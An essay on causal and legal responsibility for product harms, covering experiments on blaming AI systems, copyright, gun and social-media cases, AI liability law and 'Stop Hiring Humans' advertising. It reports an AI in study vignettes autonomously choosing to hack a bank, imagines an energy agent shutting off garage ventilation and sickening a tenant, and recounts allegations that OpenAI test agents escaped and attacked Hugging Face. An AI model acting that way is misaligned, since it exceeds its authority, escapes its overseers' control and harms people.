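In Lagnado and Channon's ambulance story, by contrast, the ambulance centre got no less blame when the wife gave the overdose deliberately. Phillips and Shaw suggest this is because she wanted her husband to die but did not plan for the ambulance centre to ignore her call. If they are right, a buyer that dismisses staff would get no less blame when the software's maker only wanted to make a sale, but might get less when the maker set out to bring about the dismissals. The comparison is loose, because a buyer is free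 to turn down a salesman, whereas the government left the workers short of food.

### Users, AI systems and developers

Carro and Lagnado added an AI system to the chain. In most of their stories, a widely used general-purpose AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after an exchange with a user, Henry Brown. British and American participants rated each contributor from 0 to 100 for cause, blame and ability to foresee the losses, and rated how likely the losses would have been without that contributor. The table gives the average ratings for cause and blame in all five studies.

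| Study | What happens | Cause | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asks for money; AI decides to hack | AI 80, user 42 | AI 78, user 45 |
| 2 | User orders the hack | User 82, AI 62 | User 87, AI 47 |
| 2 | User asks for money; AI decides to hack | AI 80, user 51 | AI 74, user 50 |
| 2 | AI chooses both the goal and the hack | AI 78, user 48 | AI 73, user 49 |
| 3 | AI orders the hack; a person carries it out | Person 84, AI 56 | Person 87, AI 57 |
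| 3 | AI asks for money; a person decides to hack | Person 93, AI 27 | Person 94, AI 26 |
| 4 | User orders the hack; developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | User 86, developer 78, AI 54 | User 88, developer 78, AI 49 |
| 4 | User asks for money; AI decides to hack; developer had tested too little | Developer 82, AI 73, user 38 | Developer 82, AI 68, user 36 |
| 5 | User orders the hack; AI has two parts | User 89, action tool 57, language model 52 | User 93, action tool 50, language model 48 |
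| 5 | User asks for money; AI with two parts decides to hack | Action tool 78, language model 69, user 25 | Action tool 79, language model 70, user 28 |

Study 1 had 50 participants and used a single story, in which Henry asks an AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides on its own to rob a bank. Participants rated the AI well above Henry on every measure, with a standardised difference of 0.78 for ratings of cause. This may be because the AI acted later, broke the law, or chose the method.

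In Study 2, about 160 participants read one of three versions, which differed in how much the AI decided for itself. When Henry ordered the hack, he got higher ratings than the AI, although he was further from the losses. The opposite happened with Adam and Ben. Carro and Lagnado's explanation is that Ben could have refused, while participants may have seen the AI as a tool under Henry's control. Once the AI chose the method, letting it choose the goal as well made no further difference. When it chose both, Henry had only told it about his political plans and his wish to fund a campaign, but participants still gave him a rating of 48 for causing the hack.

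Study 3 swapped the roles of the human and the AI, with 160 new participants. Participants gave higher ratings to whoever chose to hack the bank, but they rated a human who made that choice 93 for cause and an AI 80. When one party ordered the hack and the other carried it out, they rated the human higher in either role. People seem to hold a human more responsible than an AI for the same decision.

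Study 4 is the most relevant to technology makers because it included the developer. In one version, the developer's tests before release showed that the AI could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Participants gave the developer 78 for causing the hack, not significantly less than the 86 they gave the criminal who ordered it. They also rated the developer as better able than the criminal to foresee the losses (81 against 71), perhaps because they expected a company to know its own product. In the other version, the developer had not tested the AI enough, and participants blamed the developer more than the AI, even though the AI had decided to commit the crime.

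A court might call this developer a remote cause, but participants did not treat it as one. However, the developer had done something wrong in both versions, so these ratings do not show how people would judge a developer that had tested carefully and sold its product honestly.

Study 5 described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When Henry had only asked for money, participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the model. They rated Henry 25, compared with 51 for the equivalent story in Study 2. Henry's rating also fell, from 51 to 38, when Study 4 added the developer to the story. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility across whichever contributors the story mentions.

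That comparison is flawed because the Study 2 story included Henry's hope of funding a political campaign, and the corresponding stories in Studies 4 and 5 did not. Study 1 is a better baseline because it also left out the campaign, and his rating for cause there was 42. His rating was only 4 points lower when the story added the developer, but 17 points lower when it described the AI as two parts. The evidence that a developer draws responsibility away from the user is weak, and there is stronger evidence that people respond to how finely a story divides the causal chain, although it comes from comparing separate groups of participants.

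### Whether people see wrongdoing as causation

*Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021) uses findings about ordinary causal judgment to reinterpret the dispute over whether proximate cause is a matter of fact or policy. It begins with a New York case, *Henningsen v. Markowitz* (1928), in which William Markowitz illegally sold an air rifle to 13-year-old Richard Kevans. Richard's mother tried to return it, but Markowitz refused, and she hid it. Six months later Richard found the rifle and practised with a friend in a cellar. A shot went through the target and a hole in the door behind it, and blinded a younger boy in one eye.

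The court made Markowitz pay $23,000. It reasoned that the "active force" of his wrongdoing had not come to rest, a test it took from an article by Joseph Beale. But Beale wrote in the same article that if an explosive passes into an adult's hands, the defendant is not the proximate cause of what a child later does with it. By that reasoning, Markowitz's responsibility should have ended when Richard's mother took the rifle. Knobe and Shapiro think the court held him liable because he had behaved badly.

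Those who see proximate cause as policy would say that the court decided who should pay and then gave its decision a causal label. Knobe and Shapiro propose that the reasoning has three steps:

1. People judge whether the act itself was wrong.
2. That judgment affects whether they see the act as a cause of the harm.
3. The causal judgment then affects whether they think the actor should be liable.

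On this account, each side of the dispute is partly right, because moral judgment influences what people count as a cause, but the causal judgment still helps determine who is liable. The model fits Markowitz well, but it does not explain the "first house" rule for railway fires, which did not depend on how badly the railway had behaved.

Other experiments support the first two steps. Carro and Lagnado cite one in which acting later in the chain made almost no difference when only the earlier person had broken a norm. Summers argues that experimental psychology supports Hart and Honoré's principle that people pick out abnormal events as causes. Hart and Honoré thought that what counts as normal often depends on custom, so on their view breaking a social norm can make an act stand out as a cause.

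In the support desk case, people who see the buyer's staffing decision as ordinary business and the maker's slogan as offensive might therefore call the maker the main cause, even though the maker is further from the worker. People who see nothing wrong with the slogan might name the buyer or nobody. This prediction comes from experiments with stories about killings, a raid and a bank theft, in which someone has clearly done wrong, whereas people disagree about whether a lawful dismissal wrongs anyone.

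Even a good experiment about dismissals would only show how people judge makers, and those judgments can be wrong. Henry Brown made the same request whether the story described the AI as one system or two, so it is hard to see why he should deserve less blame when there are two. Moral judgments also influence ordinary causal judgments, so using the causal judgments as evidence against a maker is circular. If people see the labour-saving maker as a closer cause because they already disapprove of its advertising, they cannot use that closeness to justify their disapproval.

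## How courts treat makers who promote or design a harmful use

When customers harm someone by misusing a product, its maker can usually defend itself by saying that it only sold the product. American courts have tested this defense most thoroughly in copyright cases, where they have a fairly clear rule for when it fails. They apply related rules to gun makers, social media companies and AI developers, but the results are less certain.

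In the copyright cases, a customer has already infringed a copyright, and the dispute is over whether the company that supplied a machine or an internet connection is also liable. Lawyers call this secondary liability, and it has two kinds. Vicarious liability applies to a company that profits directly from the infringement and can supervise the infringer. Few makers can supervise anyone after a sale, so copyright owners often rely on contributory liability, which applies to a company that contributes to the infringement. Courts must then decide how much the company has to do, and what it has to intend, to be liable.

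### Recorders, file-sharing and internet connections

The current rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), which builds on two older decisions. In *Sony Corp. of America v. Universal City Studios* (1984), copyright owners sued the maker and retailers of the Betamax, an early home video recorder. People could use it to record television programmes and watch them later, which the Court considered lawful, or to copy programmes and sell them, which was unlawful. A lower court had held the maker liable because infringement was the recorder's major or most conspicuous use. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a company may sell copying equipment that is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

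This test is generous to makers because the recorder only had to be capable of substantial lawful use, even if most owners used it unlawfully. A stricter test would have let copyright owners take the machine away from people who used it properly because other people misused it.

*Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005) concerned two companies whose software let people exchange files directly with one another. The software had lawful uses, but the companies marketed it as a tool for infringement, and the Court held that a jury could find them liable for inducing their users to infringe. The evidence against them, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor summarises it in her separate opinion in *Cox*, was that they advertised to users of earlier infringing services, chose not to filter out infringing files, and made more money the more people used the software. The lack of filters alone would not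 have been enough, because the Court refused to base liability merely on a failure to prevent infringement.

The defendant in *Cox* was an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers. Sony Music and other copyright owners hired MarkMonitor to trace illegal music-sharing to particular connections, and it sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years. Cox had a system of warnings and suspensions, and a subscriber could lose service after 13 notices. During that period it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its system had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified in the notices. The jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion.

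An appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement. It reasoned that a company is culpable enough if it supplies a product knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe. On 25 March 2026 all nine justices of the Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended its customers to use the service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intention in only two ways:

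- Inducement: the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, as the companies in *Grokster* did.
- A tailored service: the service has no substantial or commercially significant use apart from infringement.

Cox had done neither. It had discouraged infringement, however half-heartedly, and people use internet connections for a great many lawful purposes.

Thomas relied partly on the 1911 case *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers*. A company had made a film of the novel *Ben-Hur* without permission and sold copies to exhibitors. The Court held it liable for the screenings because it "not only expected but invoked by advertisement" that use of its films. The justices added that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of what the buyer would do was not enough.

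This is much harder to prove than foreseeability. After 163,148 notices, Cox could foresee the next infringement. Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected an older standard, under which a provider was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed that there are only two ways to prove intent. She pointed out that the Court in *Grokster* had expressly left room for other common-law rules, such as liability for aiding and abetting. Under those rules, a court can treat people as intending a result if they were certain or nearly certain that it would follow from their actions. Her example is someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. A court could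 hold the giver liable for the shooting even if the giver didn't want anyone to get hurt.

She still found for Cox because each notice identified an internet connection, not a person. After three notices about a family home, Cox would know that somebody was almost certain to infringe there again, but not whether it would be a parent, a child or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also sold connections to regional providers that had thousands of customers of their own.

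The two approaches differ most when a seller knows what a particular buyer plans to do. Sotomayor imagines a customer who tells a shop that he needs a new internet connection because his last provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, she says, the shop can sell him one without risking liability. She seems to be right, since the shop has not encouraged piracy and the connection has plenty of lawful uses. She also objects that the rule makes a 1998 law pointless. That law protected internet providers from some copyright claims if they had a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, and a provider that faces no liability does not need protection. Thomas answered that the 1998 law only created defences and did not make anyone liable.

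The majority's rule lets a company know in advance what it may sell. But it is a rule of federal copyright law, and Thomas justified it partly by pointing out that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. The rule does not govern how a state court decides whether the maker of a dangerous product is responsible for an injury.

### Guns and wrongful marketing

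American gun makers have a special defence when they are sued over a customer's act, which is usually a violent crime. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most civil suits over harm that other people do by misusing guns. One exception allows suits against a maker or seller that knowingly violated a statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of firearms, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm.

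Families of people killed in the 2012 massacre at Sandy Hook Elementary School used this exception. The gunman, Adam Lanza, had a Bushmaster XM15-E2S semi-automatic rifle. According to Justia's summary of *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC*, the estates of nine victims claimed that the companies behind the rifle had knowingly promoted it to civilians for "offensive, military style combat missions". They argued that this promotion violated Connecticut's Unfair Trade Practices Act, which a 2019 Harvard Law Review essay calls "a very general statute".

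The leading decision is the Connecticut Supreme Court's *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC* (2019). The court rejected most of the families' claims but allowed the marketing claim to proceed by four votes to three, according to Day Pitney's *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019). The majority held that the state law qualified for the exception insofar as it prohibits unethical advertising of dangerous products for illegal purposes. The dissenters thought Congress had meant the exception to cover only statutes that specifically regulate the sale or marketing of firearms.

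The ruling only allowed the families to try to prove their case. They still had to link the advertisements to the shooting, although Lanza's mother had bought the rifle. They alleged that he chose it for the attack partly because its makers had associated it with the military. The Connecticut Supreme Court conceded that proving such a link might be a "Herculean task". In *Remington Arms Co. v. Soto* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the decision. The families settled with the insurers of Remington, the manufacturer, for $73 million in 2022, so no jury decided whether the advertising had influenced Lanza.

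Mexico made a different argument under the same exception. The country has a single gun store and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, yet its government says that as many as 90 per cent of the guns found at its crime scenes came from the United States. In 2021 it sued seven American manufacturers for aiding and abetting dealers who unlawfully sold guns to traffickers supplying drug cartels. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025).

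Mexico's main allegation was that the makers kept supplying dealers they knew to be selling to traffickers. It also alleged that they failed to control their distribution networks, and that they designed and marketed guns to suit cartel members' tastes. As evidence that the makers designed guns for the cartels, Mexico cited serial numbers that criminals could scratch off and military-style weapons, including a .50 calibre sniper rifle that cartels had used against the police and army. It also cited three Colt pistols with Spanish names: "El Jefe", "El Grito" and "Emiliano Zapata 1911". The last carries a picture of the Mexican revolutionary and a motto about preferring death to a life on one's knees.

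Responding to this allegation, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that military-style rifles are widely legal and popular with ordinary buyers, and that a maker does not assist in crime just because cartel members like the same guns. She added that the pistols might appeal to cartels but also to "millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans", and that federal law does not require makers to use serial numbers that nobody can remove.

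To aid and abet a crime, a person has to take part in it as something he wishes to bring about, and try to make it succeed. Kagan contrasted Mexico's claim with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld a mail-order pharmacy's conviction for helping a small-town doctor distribute narcotics. The pharmacy sold him 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, at least 300 times as much of the drug as an average doctor needed. It also gave him discounts on his largest orders and used "high-pressure sales methods", even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

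The gun makers had done nothing comparable. They sold to independent distributors, not directly to dealers, and Mexico itself alleged that they treated rogue dealers just like honest ones. Kagan compared them to the social media companies in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Victims of an ISIS attack had sued those companies because ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment and at most "stood back and watched".

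Her treatment of the pistols leaves out the possibility that a gun with many lawful buyers also has features its maker added to please the unlawful ones. But Mexico needed evidence of that purpose, such as a memo about what cartel members like, because the names and pictures alone were consistent with an innocent purpose. ASIL's *Mexico v. Smith & Wesson*, which describes an earlier stage of the suit, reports that Mexico expected to find such evidence in the companies' records. The case ended before Mexico could examine them.

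The Court did not decide whether the makers' conduct was a proximate cause of Mexico's injuries, because Mexico had not adequately alleged aiding and abetting. According to ASIL, the companies had argued that the injuries resulted from a "long and attenuated chain" of independent criminals. A gun passed from the maker to a distributor, a dealer, a trafficker and a cartel before anyone fired it at a crime scene. The appeals court had nevertheless found it plausible that the makers proximately caused the harm.

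The wording of the 2005 Act gives some reason to doubt that a criminal's free choice always supersedes a gun maker's conduct. The exception allows certain suits over guns that somebody else misused, but only if the maker's violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Hardly any suit could meet that condition if the shooter's choice always broke the causal chain, so Congress seems to have assumed that a maker's violation can still be a proximate cause of a shooting.

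Justices Thomas and Jackson added comments about the violation itself. Thomas suggested that a plaintiff may first need a separate finding that the maker broke the law, which would have stopped the Sandy Hook families from suing when they did. Jackson thought Mexico's basic mistake was failing to properly identify any statute that the makers violated. The dispute over the length of the causal chain therefore matters only if the plaintiff can first identify a law that the maker broke.

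### What an advertisement can prove

Marketing matters for different reasons in these cases, and an advertisement that is good evidence of one thing may be poor evidence of another.

In *Grokster*, the Court treated the companies' marketing as evidence of an unlawful purpose, and said it therefore did not matter whether the messages had reached anyone. If a software company drafts a campaign urging people to pirate films and then cancels it, the campaign has not caused any piracy. But the draft, like an internal email with the same message, is still good evidence of why the company sells the software.

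Marketing can also be a cause of what a customer does. To win, the Sandy Hook families had to show that the marketing contributed to the massacre, not just that the companies had a bad attitude. The pharmacy's discounts probably also contributed, by giving the doctor a reason to buy more. Marketing like this motivates the customer rather than enabling them, and it can do so without a bad intention. A car maker's commercials might encourage some viewers to speed even though the company only wanted to sell cars.

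Finally, marketing can be a sign of a product's main use. Mexico asked the Court to infer from the names and decoration of Colt's pistols that Colt had made them for cartels. Such evidence is usually weak because a product can have important uses that its maker never advertises. It is weaker still under the rule in *Cox*, since a product is not tailored to infringement if it has any other substantial use. The recorder in *Sony* passed that test even though a lower court had found that infringement was its major use. By the same reasoning, a device that is good only for infringement fails the test even if its maker advertises a lawful use.

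Suppose a company advertises a drone as ideal for spying on neighbours. The advertisement is strong evidence that the company wanted customers to spy. But if one customer bought the drone second-hand, never saw the advertisement and had been spying on his neighbours for years, the advertisement did not cause his spying. And if most buyers photograph landscapes, the advertisement is a misleading guide to the drone's main use. A court that treated intent, causation and main use as a single question could easily hold the company liable, or excuse it, for the wrong reason.

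The marketing in *Soto* was also the alleged violation. The Connecticut law prohibits certain kinds of advertising, so the families did not have to prove that the companies had joined in Lanza's crime. Mexico had to prove that the makers had joined in unlawful sales, and marketing could serve only as evidence of that. This difference explains much of why the families' claim survived and Mexico's failed.

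Advertising does not make a lawful use unlawful in any of these roles. Sony had encouraged people to record their favourite shows and build a library of them, and the Court observed in *Grokster* that neither use was necessarily infringing. A company that promotes a lawful use has not induced an infringement, however openly it promotes that use and however many customers take it up.

### Harmful design

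A maker can also be liable for a product's design, whatever its advertisements say. On 25 March 2026, the same day as the decision in *Cox*, a Los Angeles jury found against YouTube and Meta, which owns Instagram. The plaintiff, a young woman, said that she had become addicted to their services as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. Her lawyers blamed design features such as endless scrolling and videos that play automatically.

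The jury found the companies negligent and found that their negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, assigning 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. It also awarded $3 million in punitive damages, which in California require proof of malice, oppression or fraud.

California judges tell juries that a "substantial factor" is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause. A jury can therefore find a company responsible without working out how much of a teenager's distress came from an app and how much from school or family. The instruction also combines two questions that lawyers often separate: whether something contributed to the harm, and whether it was too remote. A juror who thinks a cause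 too remote can conclude that it was not substantial.

When jurors divide responsibility, they can consider how badly each defendant behaved as well as how much it contributed to the harm, and the percentages don't show how they weighed the two. A juror who thought both services had done equal damage could still have given Meta the larger share for being more careless, so the 70/30 split doesn't prove that one cause can contribute more than another.

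In this case the customer had broken no law and was herself the person harmed. The question was whether the companies had carelessly caused an injury that the law recognises, not whether they had encouraged someone else's crime. On Hart and Honoré's account, her decision to keep scrolling would break the causal chain only if it were fully voluntary. Nobody forced her to pick up the phone, but a child's decision to continue is doubtful as a free choice if the design makes it hard to stop.

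The Betamax test also fits this sort of claim badly. Instagram and YouTube have substantial lawful uses, and the plaintiff had used them lawfully. A copyright court asks about lawful uses to determine whether the maker intended an unlawful one. But a product can be entirely lawful to use and still be carelessly designed, like a car with bad brakes.

### When the product itself acts

An AI agent can take a harmful step that neither its developer nor its user asked for. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warned that such systems can behave in ways developers and deployers do not foresee. Courts may then struggle to apply legal concepts that depend on foreseeability and blameworthy conduct.

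The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316*, which the governor approved in October 2025, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. It forbids the defendant to argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In the terms lawyers use for human intermediaries, an AI's autonomous behaviour cannot by itself be a superseding cause.

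Suppose a building manager tells an AI agent to reduce energy costs. The agent turns off the ventilation in the underground garage at night, and exhaust fumes make a tenant ill. Under the statute, neither the developer nor the manager can escape liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

But the statute does not make either of them liable. The tenant would still have to prove a ground of liability, such as carelessness, and a causal link to the illness. The defendants could offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The developer might say that it had tested the agent in hundreds of buildings and never seen it touch the ventilation, or that the manager had ignored an alarm. Permitted and forbidden arguments may be hard to tell apart, because "nobody could have expected the agent to do this" and "the agent did this on its own" can rest on the same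 facts.

The rule goes against some people's intuitions. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants rated an AI that decided by itself to hack a bank as more of a cause than its user. They may have been right about the causation, but an AI has no money, so if a court assigned most of the fault for the fumes to the agent, the tenant would have nobody to collect that share from.

A more recent Californian case concerns an AI that did not yet have any customers. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet in July 2026, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on the platform that lasted about two and a half days.

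The attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. He also alleges that it deliberately omitted or removed safeguards it uses in its public models, that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

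This argument, like most about foreseeability, depends on the kind of harm, so OpenAI did not have to predict which company its agents would attack, or how. Bonta says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it would have trouble calling a cyberattack by its own AI an unexpected kind of harm. The company could reply that it expected such attacks from criminals, not from inside a test environment that it had reason to think secure. Much would then depend on what OpenAI knew by July. Bonta says it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but only incidents before the attack could have served as a warning.

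OpenAI's public warnings are evidence of what it knew, much as the messages in *Grokster* were evidence of what the companies wanted. Bonta alleges that the company's public assurances that it tested models securely are misleading and part of the wrongdoing, as the marketing was in *Soto*. The state relies on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Scripps News reported the nuisance claim in *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). The state wants an injunction and civil penalties, and it has yet to prove its allegations.

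In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose holding the people who design and use AI programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care. They think that AI programs lack intentions, so a rule that depends on the wrongdoer's intention could leave no one liable when a program does the harm. Under their proposal, a court would divide fault by holding the developer liable for careless design and the user liable for careless use.

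In the garage, a court could then find the developer at fault for never testing whether the agent would turn off safety equipment, and the manager at fault for ignoring the alarm. It would not have to decide whose conduct was the closer cause of the tenant's illness, or whether the agent was an intervening cause. But under the proposal the tenant would get nothing if both were careful, unless the law makes one of them pay regardless of fault. The proposal also would not help the local electricity company, which may lose a good deal of money if the agent works well and the building uses less power. The developer foresaw and intended that loss, and probably advertised the lower power use, but losing a customer's business in this way is not a legal wrong.

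## Whether advertising a product as labour-saving brings its maker closer to the displaced worker

Suppose again that two makers sell identical support software, one as a helpful tool and the other as a way to run a support desk with 60 people instead of 100. Someone who thinks the second maker is closer to the dismissed workers could argue as follows:

1. The maker foresees that some buyers will use the product to cut staff.
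2. The maker's pitch gives buyers a reason to cut staff.
3. Some buyers act on that reason.
4. Someone who supplies both the means and the reason for another person's act shares responsibility for its result.
5. The maker is therefore closer to the workers' loss than the seller of a neutral tool, who supplies only the means.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion follows only if "closer" means "more responsible", because premise 4 is about responsibility, not the order of events. The argument also leaves out workers displaced by a buyer who never saw the pitch or ignored it, since the maker gave that buyer only the means to displace them.

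### What a pitch can change

Advertising a product as labour-saving cannot literally shorten the causal chain between its maker and the displaced worker. A maker that advertises this way and one that does not both design, market and sell their products, and both leave staffing to the buyer. If the advertising works, it is because a manager reads it, believes it and plans around it, and a detailed account of the chain would have to include those steps as extra links.

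Advertising a product as labour-saving may still change other things people mean by the length of a causal chain. It may bear on the maker's intent, since a maker who promises savings on wages presumably wants buyers to achieve them, if only because disappointed customers cancel. It may also make the buyer's choice less independent, since courts are less willing to treat a later act as a superseding cause when the earlier actor supplied the motive. It changes foresight least, because a maker should expect some job cuts whether or not it advertises the product this way.

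The pitch may also make dismissals more likely. In an invented example, a firm has a 0.3 chance of buying the software whichever pitch it hears. Its chance of then dismissing staff is 0.2 if it bought a "helpful tool" and 0.6 if it bought a way to employ fewer people. The risk that a firm buys the software and dismisses staff is therefore 0.06 (0.3 × 0.2) with the first pitch and 0.18 (0.3 × 0.6) with the second. That is three times the risk, though the chain has the same main steps.

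These numbers also give the chance that the pitch mattered to a particular worker. Out of 100 firms that hear the labour-saving pitch, 18 dismiss staff, and 6 would have done so after the other pitch. If the labour-saving pitch never prevents a dismissal, the remaining 12 firms dismissed staff because they heard it instead of the other pitch. A worker at one of the 18 firms who knows nothing else about the employer could put the chance that the pitch led to the dismissals there at 12 in 18, or two in three.

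All of this assumes that the pitch changes what a given firm does, but it might instead attract different firms. A promise to cut the wage bill appeals to managers who already plan to cut it, and may put off managers who don't. The maker's records would still show dismissals at 60 per cent of its customers, even if the pitch had changed nobody's mind about staffing.

In practice, purchases would not stay fixed either. If an offensive slogan drove away two-thirds of the buyers, the chance of a purchase would fall to 0.1 and the overall risk to 0.06, the same as for the helpful tool. If the slogan made the product famous and raised the chance of a purchase to 0.5, the overall risk would be 0.3.

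### Four products

The argument should put some products closer to displaced workers than others. One way to test it is to ask whether the buyer has to employ fewer people to get what they are paying for.

| Product | What the buyer pays for | Must the buyer employ fewer people to benefit? | How well the argument fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Quick, accurate calculation | No | Hardly at all |
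| General-purpose AI model | Text, code and answers for any use the buyer chooses | No | Only if the maker also promotes staff cuts |
| Assistant sold to help staff | More or better work from each employee | No, though the buyer may choose to | Weakly |
| "AI employee" priced against salaries | A person's work at a fraction of the pay | Yes, or leave a post unfilled | Best |

The maker of a spreadsheet can foresee that some firms will need fewer bookkeepers, so premise 1 is true of the maker. But premise 2 is false, because a maker who offers quick calculation isn't suggesting what firms should do with their bookkeepers.

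A general-purpose model is harder to classify as labour-saving because its maker can advertise it to students as a tutor and to finance directors as a substitute for staff. OpenAI's story about Klarna, which compares the company's AI assistant to 700 full-time agents, gives managers a figure to compare with their own payroll, even though the model behind the assistant has many other uses. The argument from advertising therefore applies to particular pitches for a general-purpose model, not to the model itself.

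A maker's pricing can distinguish the last two products better than its slogans do. Suppose the maker of an assistant charges a monthly fee for each employee who uses it. If a buyer dismisses 40 of its 100 users, the maker loses 40 subscriptions, so it has a financial reason to want those employees to stay. The seller of an "AI employee" compares its fee with a salary, and the buyer gets the advertised saving only by not paying that salary. So a price list alone can satisfy premise 2.

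However, a firm can save a salary without dismissing anyone. It can leave a post empty when someone retires, or decide not to create a new one. The person who loses is then a potential applicant who will never know that the job might have existed. That person may be as badly off as a dismissed worker, but it is much harder to identify them, or to say that the maker is "close" to them.

### Artisan

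Artisan's "Stop Hiring Humans" campaign looks like a clear example of the fourth product. Its software agent, Ava, does part of the job of a business development representative, a junior salesperson who finds and contacts possible customers. The company said Ava worked with "no human input" and cost 96 per cent less than hiring a person for the same role, according to Kowatek's *AI company trolls San Francisco with billboards saying “stop hiring humans”*.

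The campaign began in October 2024. PetaPixel's *Billboards Around San Francisco Urge You to ‘Stop Hiring Humans’* (2024) describes advertisements on bus shelters, buildings and freeway billboards, including one that invited passers-by to "interview" Ava and gave a phone number. Other slogans compared workers unfavourably with software, including two listed by Gizmodo, "Hire Artisans, not humans" and "Artisans won't complain about work-life balance".

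Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, the chief executive, has repeatedly said that he didn't mean it. AIM Research's *$25 Million Says You Shouldn’t Hire Humans* reports that when TechCrunch asked him whether he believed humans should be replaced, he said no and called the line "mostly just for attention". He told a newspaper that the advertisements were "deliberate ragebait", according to IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Campaign Returns to San Francisco* (2026).

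The company's own hiring partly supports him. While Artisan was telling other firms to stop hiring humans, it had 35 employees and was looking for 22 more, some of them in sales, according to IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities*. When it retired the slogan in August 2026, it announced that it was hiring its first human BDR.

But a company usually seeks attention to win customers, and Artisan's job advertisement for a growth manager, on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, lists the billboards among the "bold stunts" that bring them in. The billboards seem to have worked. Carmichael-Jack told Startups Magazine that the campaign had led to thousands of sales meetings, and that October and November 2024 were the company's best months so far, with more than $2 million in new annual recurring revenue.

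These figures show that more firms considered or bought Ava, but not what those firms did with their staff afterwards. In terms of the invented numbers, the campaign raised the chance of a purchase, but nobody has shown that it raised the chance of a dismissal after a purchase. An advertisement that didn't mention replacing workers might have increased the overall risk to them just as much if it had sold as much software.

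Artisan softened the message in stages. It added asterisks to newer billboards, one of which qualified "Stop Hiring Humans" with "For Work They Hate". A plane still towed the unqualified slogan over San Francisco in April 2026. The company retired the slogan and replaced it with "Be More Human", according to Spot and Web's *Dopo “Stop Hiring Humans”, Artisan cambia rotta* (2026).

Artisan adopted a gentler slogan but still claimed that its product saves labour. In the essay explaining why the old slogan was retired, Carmichael-Jack predicts that Artisan's one human BDR, with Ava doing everything except the phone calls, will outperform most companies' entire BDR teams. He also advises companies to use AI to get five times the output from the people they have, rather than the same output from a fifth of the team. A sales director could take that advice, or could conclude from his prediction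 that one person can do a whole team's work and cut the team to one.

The campaign may also have hurt people even if it led to no job losses. Ian Molloy, a classroom assistant in San Francisco, said that the constant presence of AI billboards filled him with "existential dread". Advertisers cause that kind of distress directly, with no employer's decision in between. Some of the anger at Artisan may be about the insult, and people can fairly blame the company for that without showing that the campaign brings it any closer to a dismissed salesperson. Britain's advertising regulator received complaints about Artisan's London advertisements but decided they were unlikely to cause "serious or widespread offence", according to UKTN (2025).

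### The self-acting mule

Artisan advertised loudly, but no dismissal has been documented. The history of the self-acting mule is nearly the reverse. A mule spins cotton into yarn, and in the early nineteenth century a skilled man had to control its moving carriage and wind on the thread. These spinners earned the highest wages in the mill, and when they went on strike, everyone else had to stop work too.

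*Richard Roberts by Samuel Smiles* describes how the replacement came about. During a long strike in 1824, the mill owners looked for someone who could make the mule run by itself, but every mechanic they asked thought it impossible. A Mr Ashton of Stalybridge and two other owners called on Richard Roberts, a Manchester engineer, who told them that he knew nothing about cotton-spinning. A second visit got no further. On the third, they appealed to his business partner, but Roberts had been thinking about the problem since the first visit. After four months' study he built a machine that a few boys and girls could look after, and he patented it in 1825.

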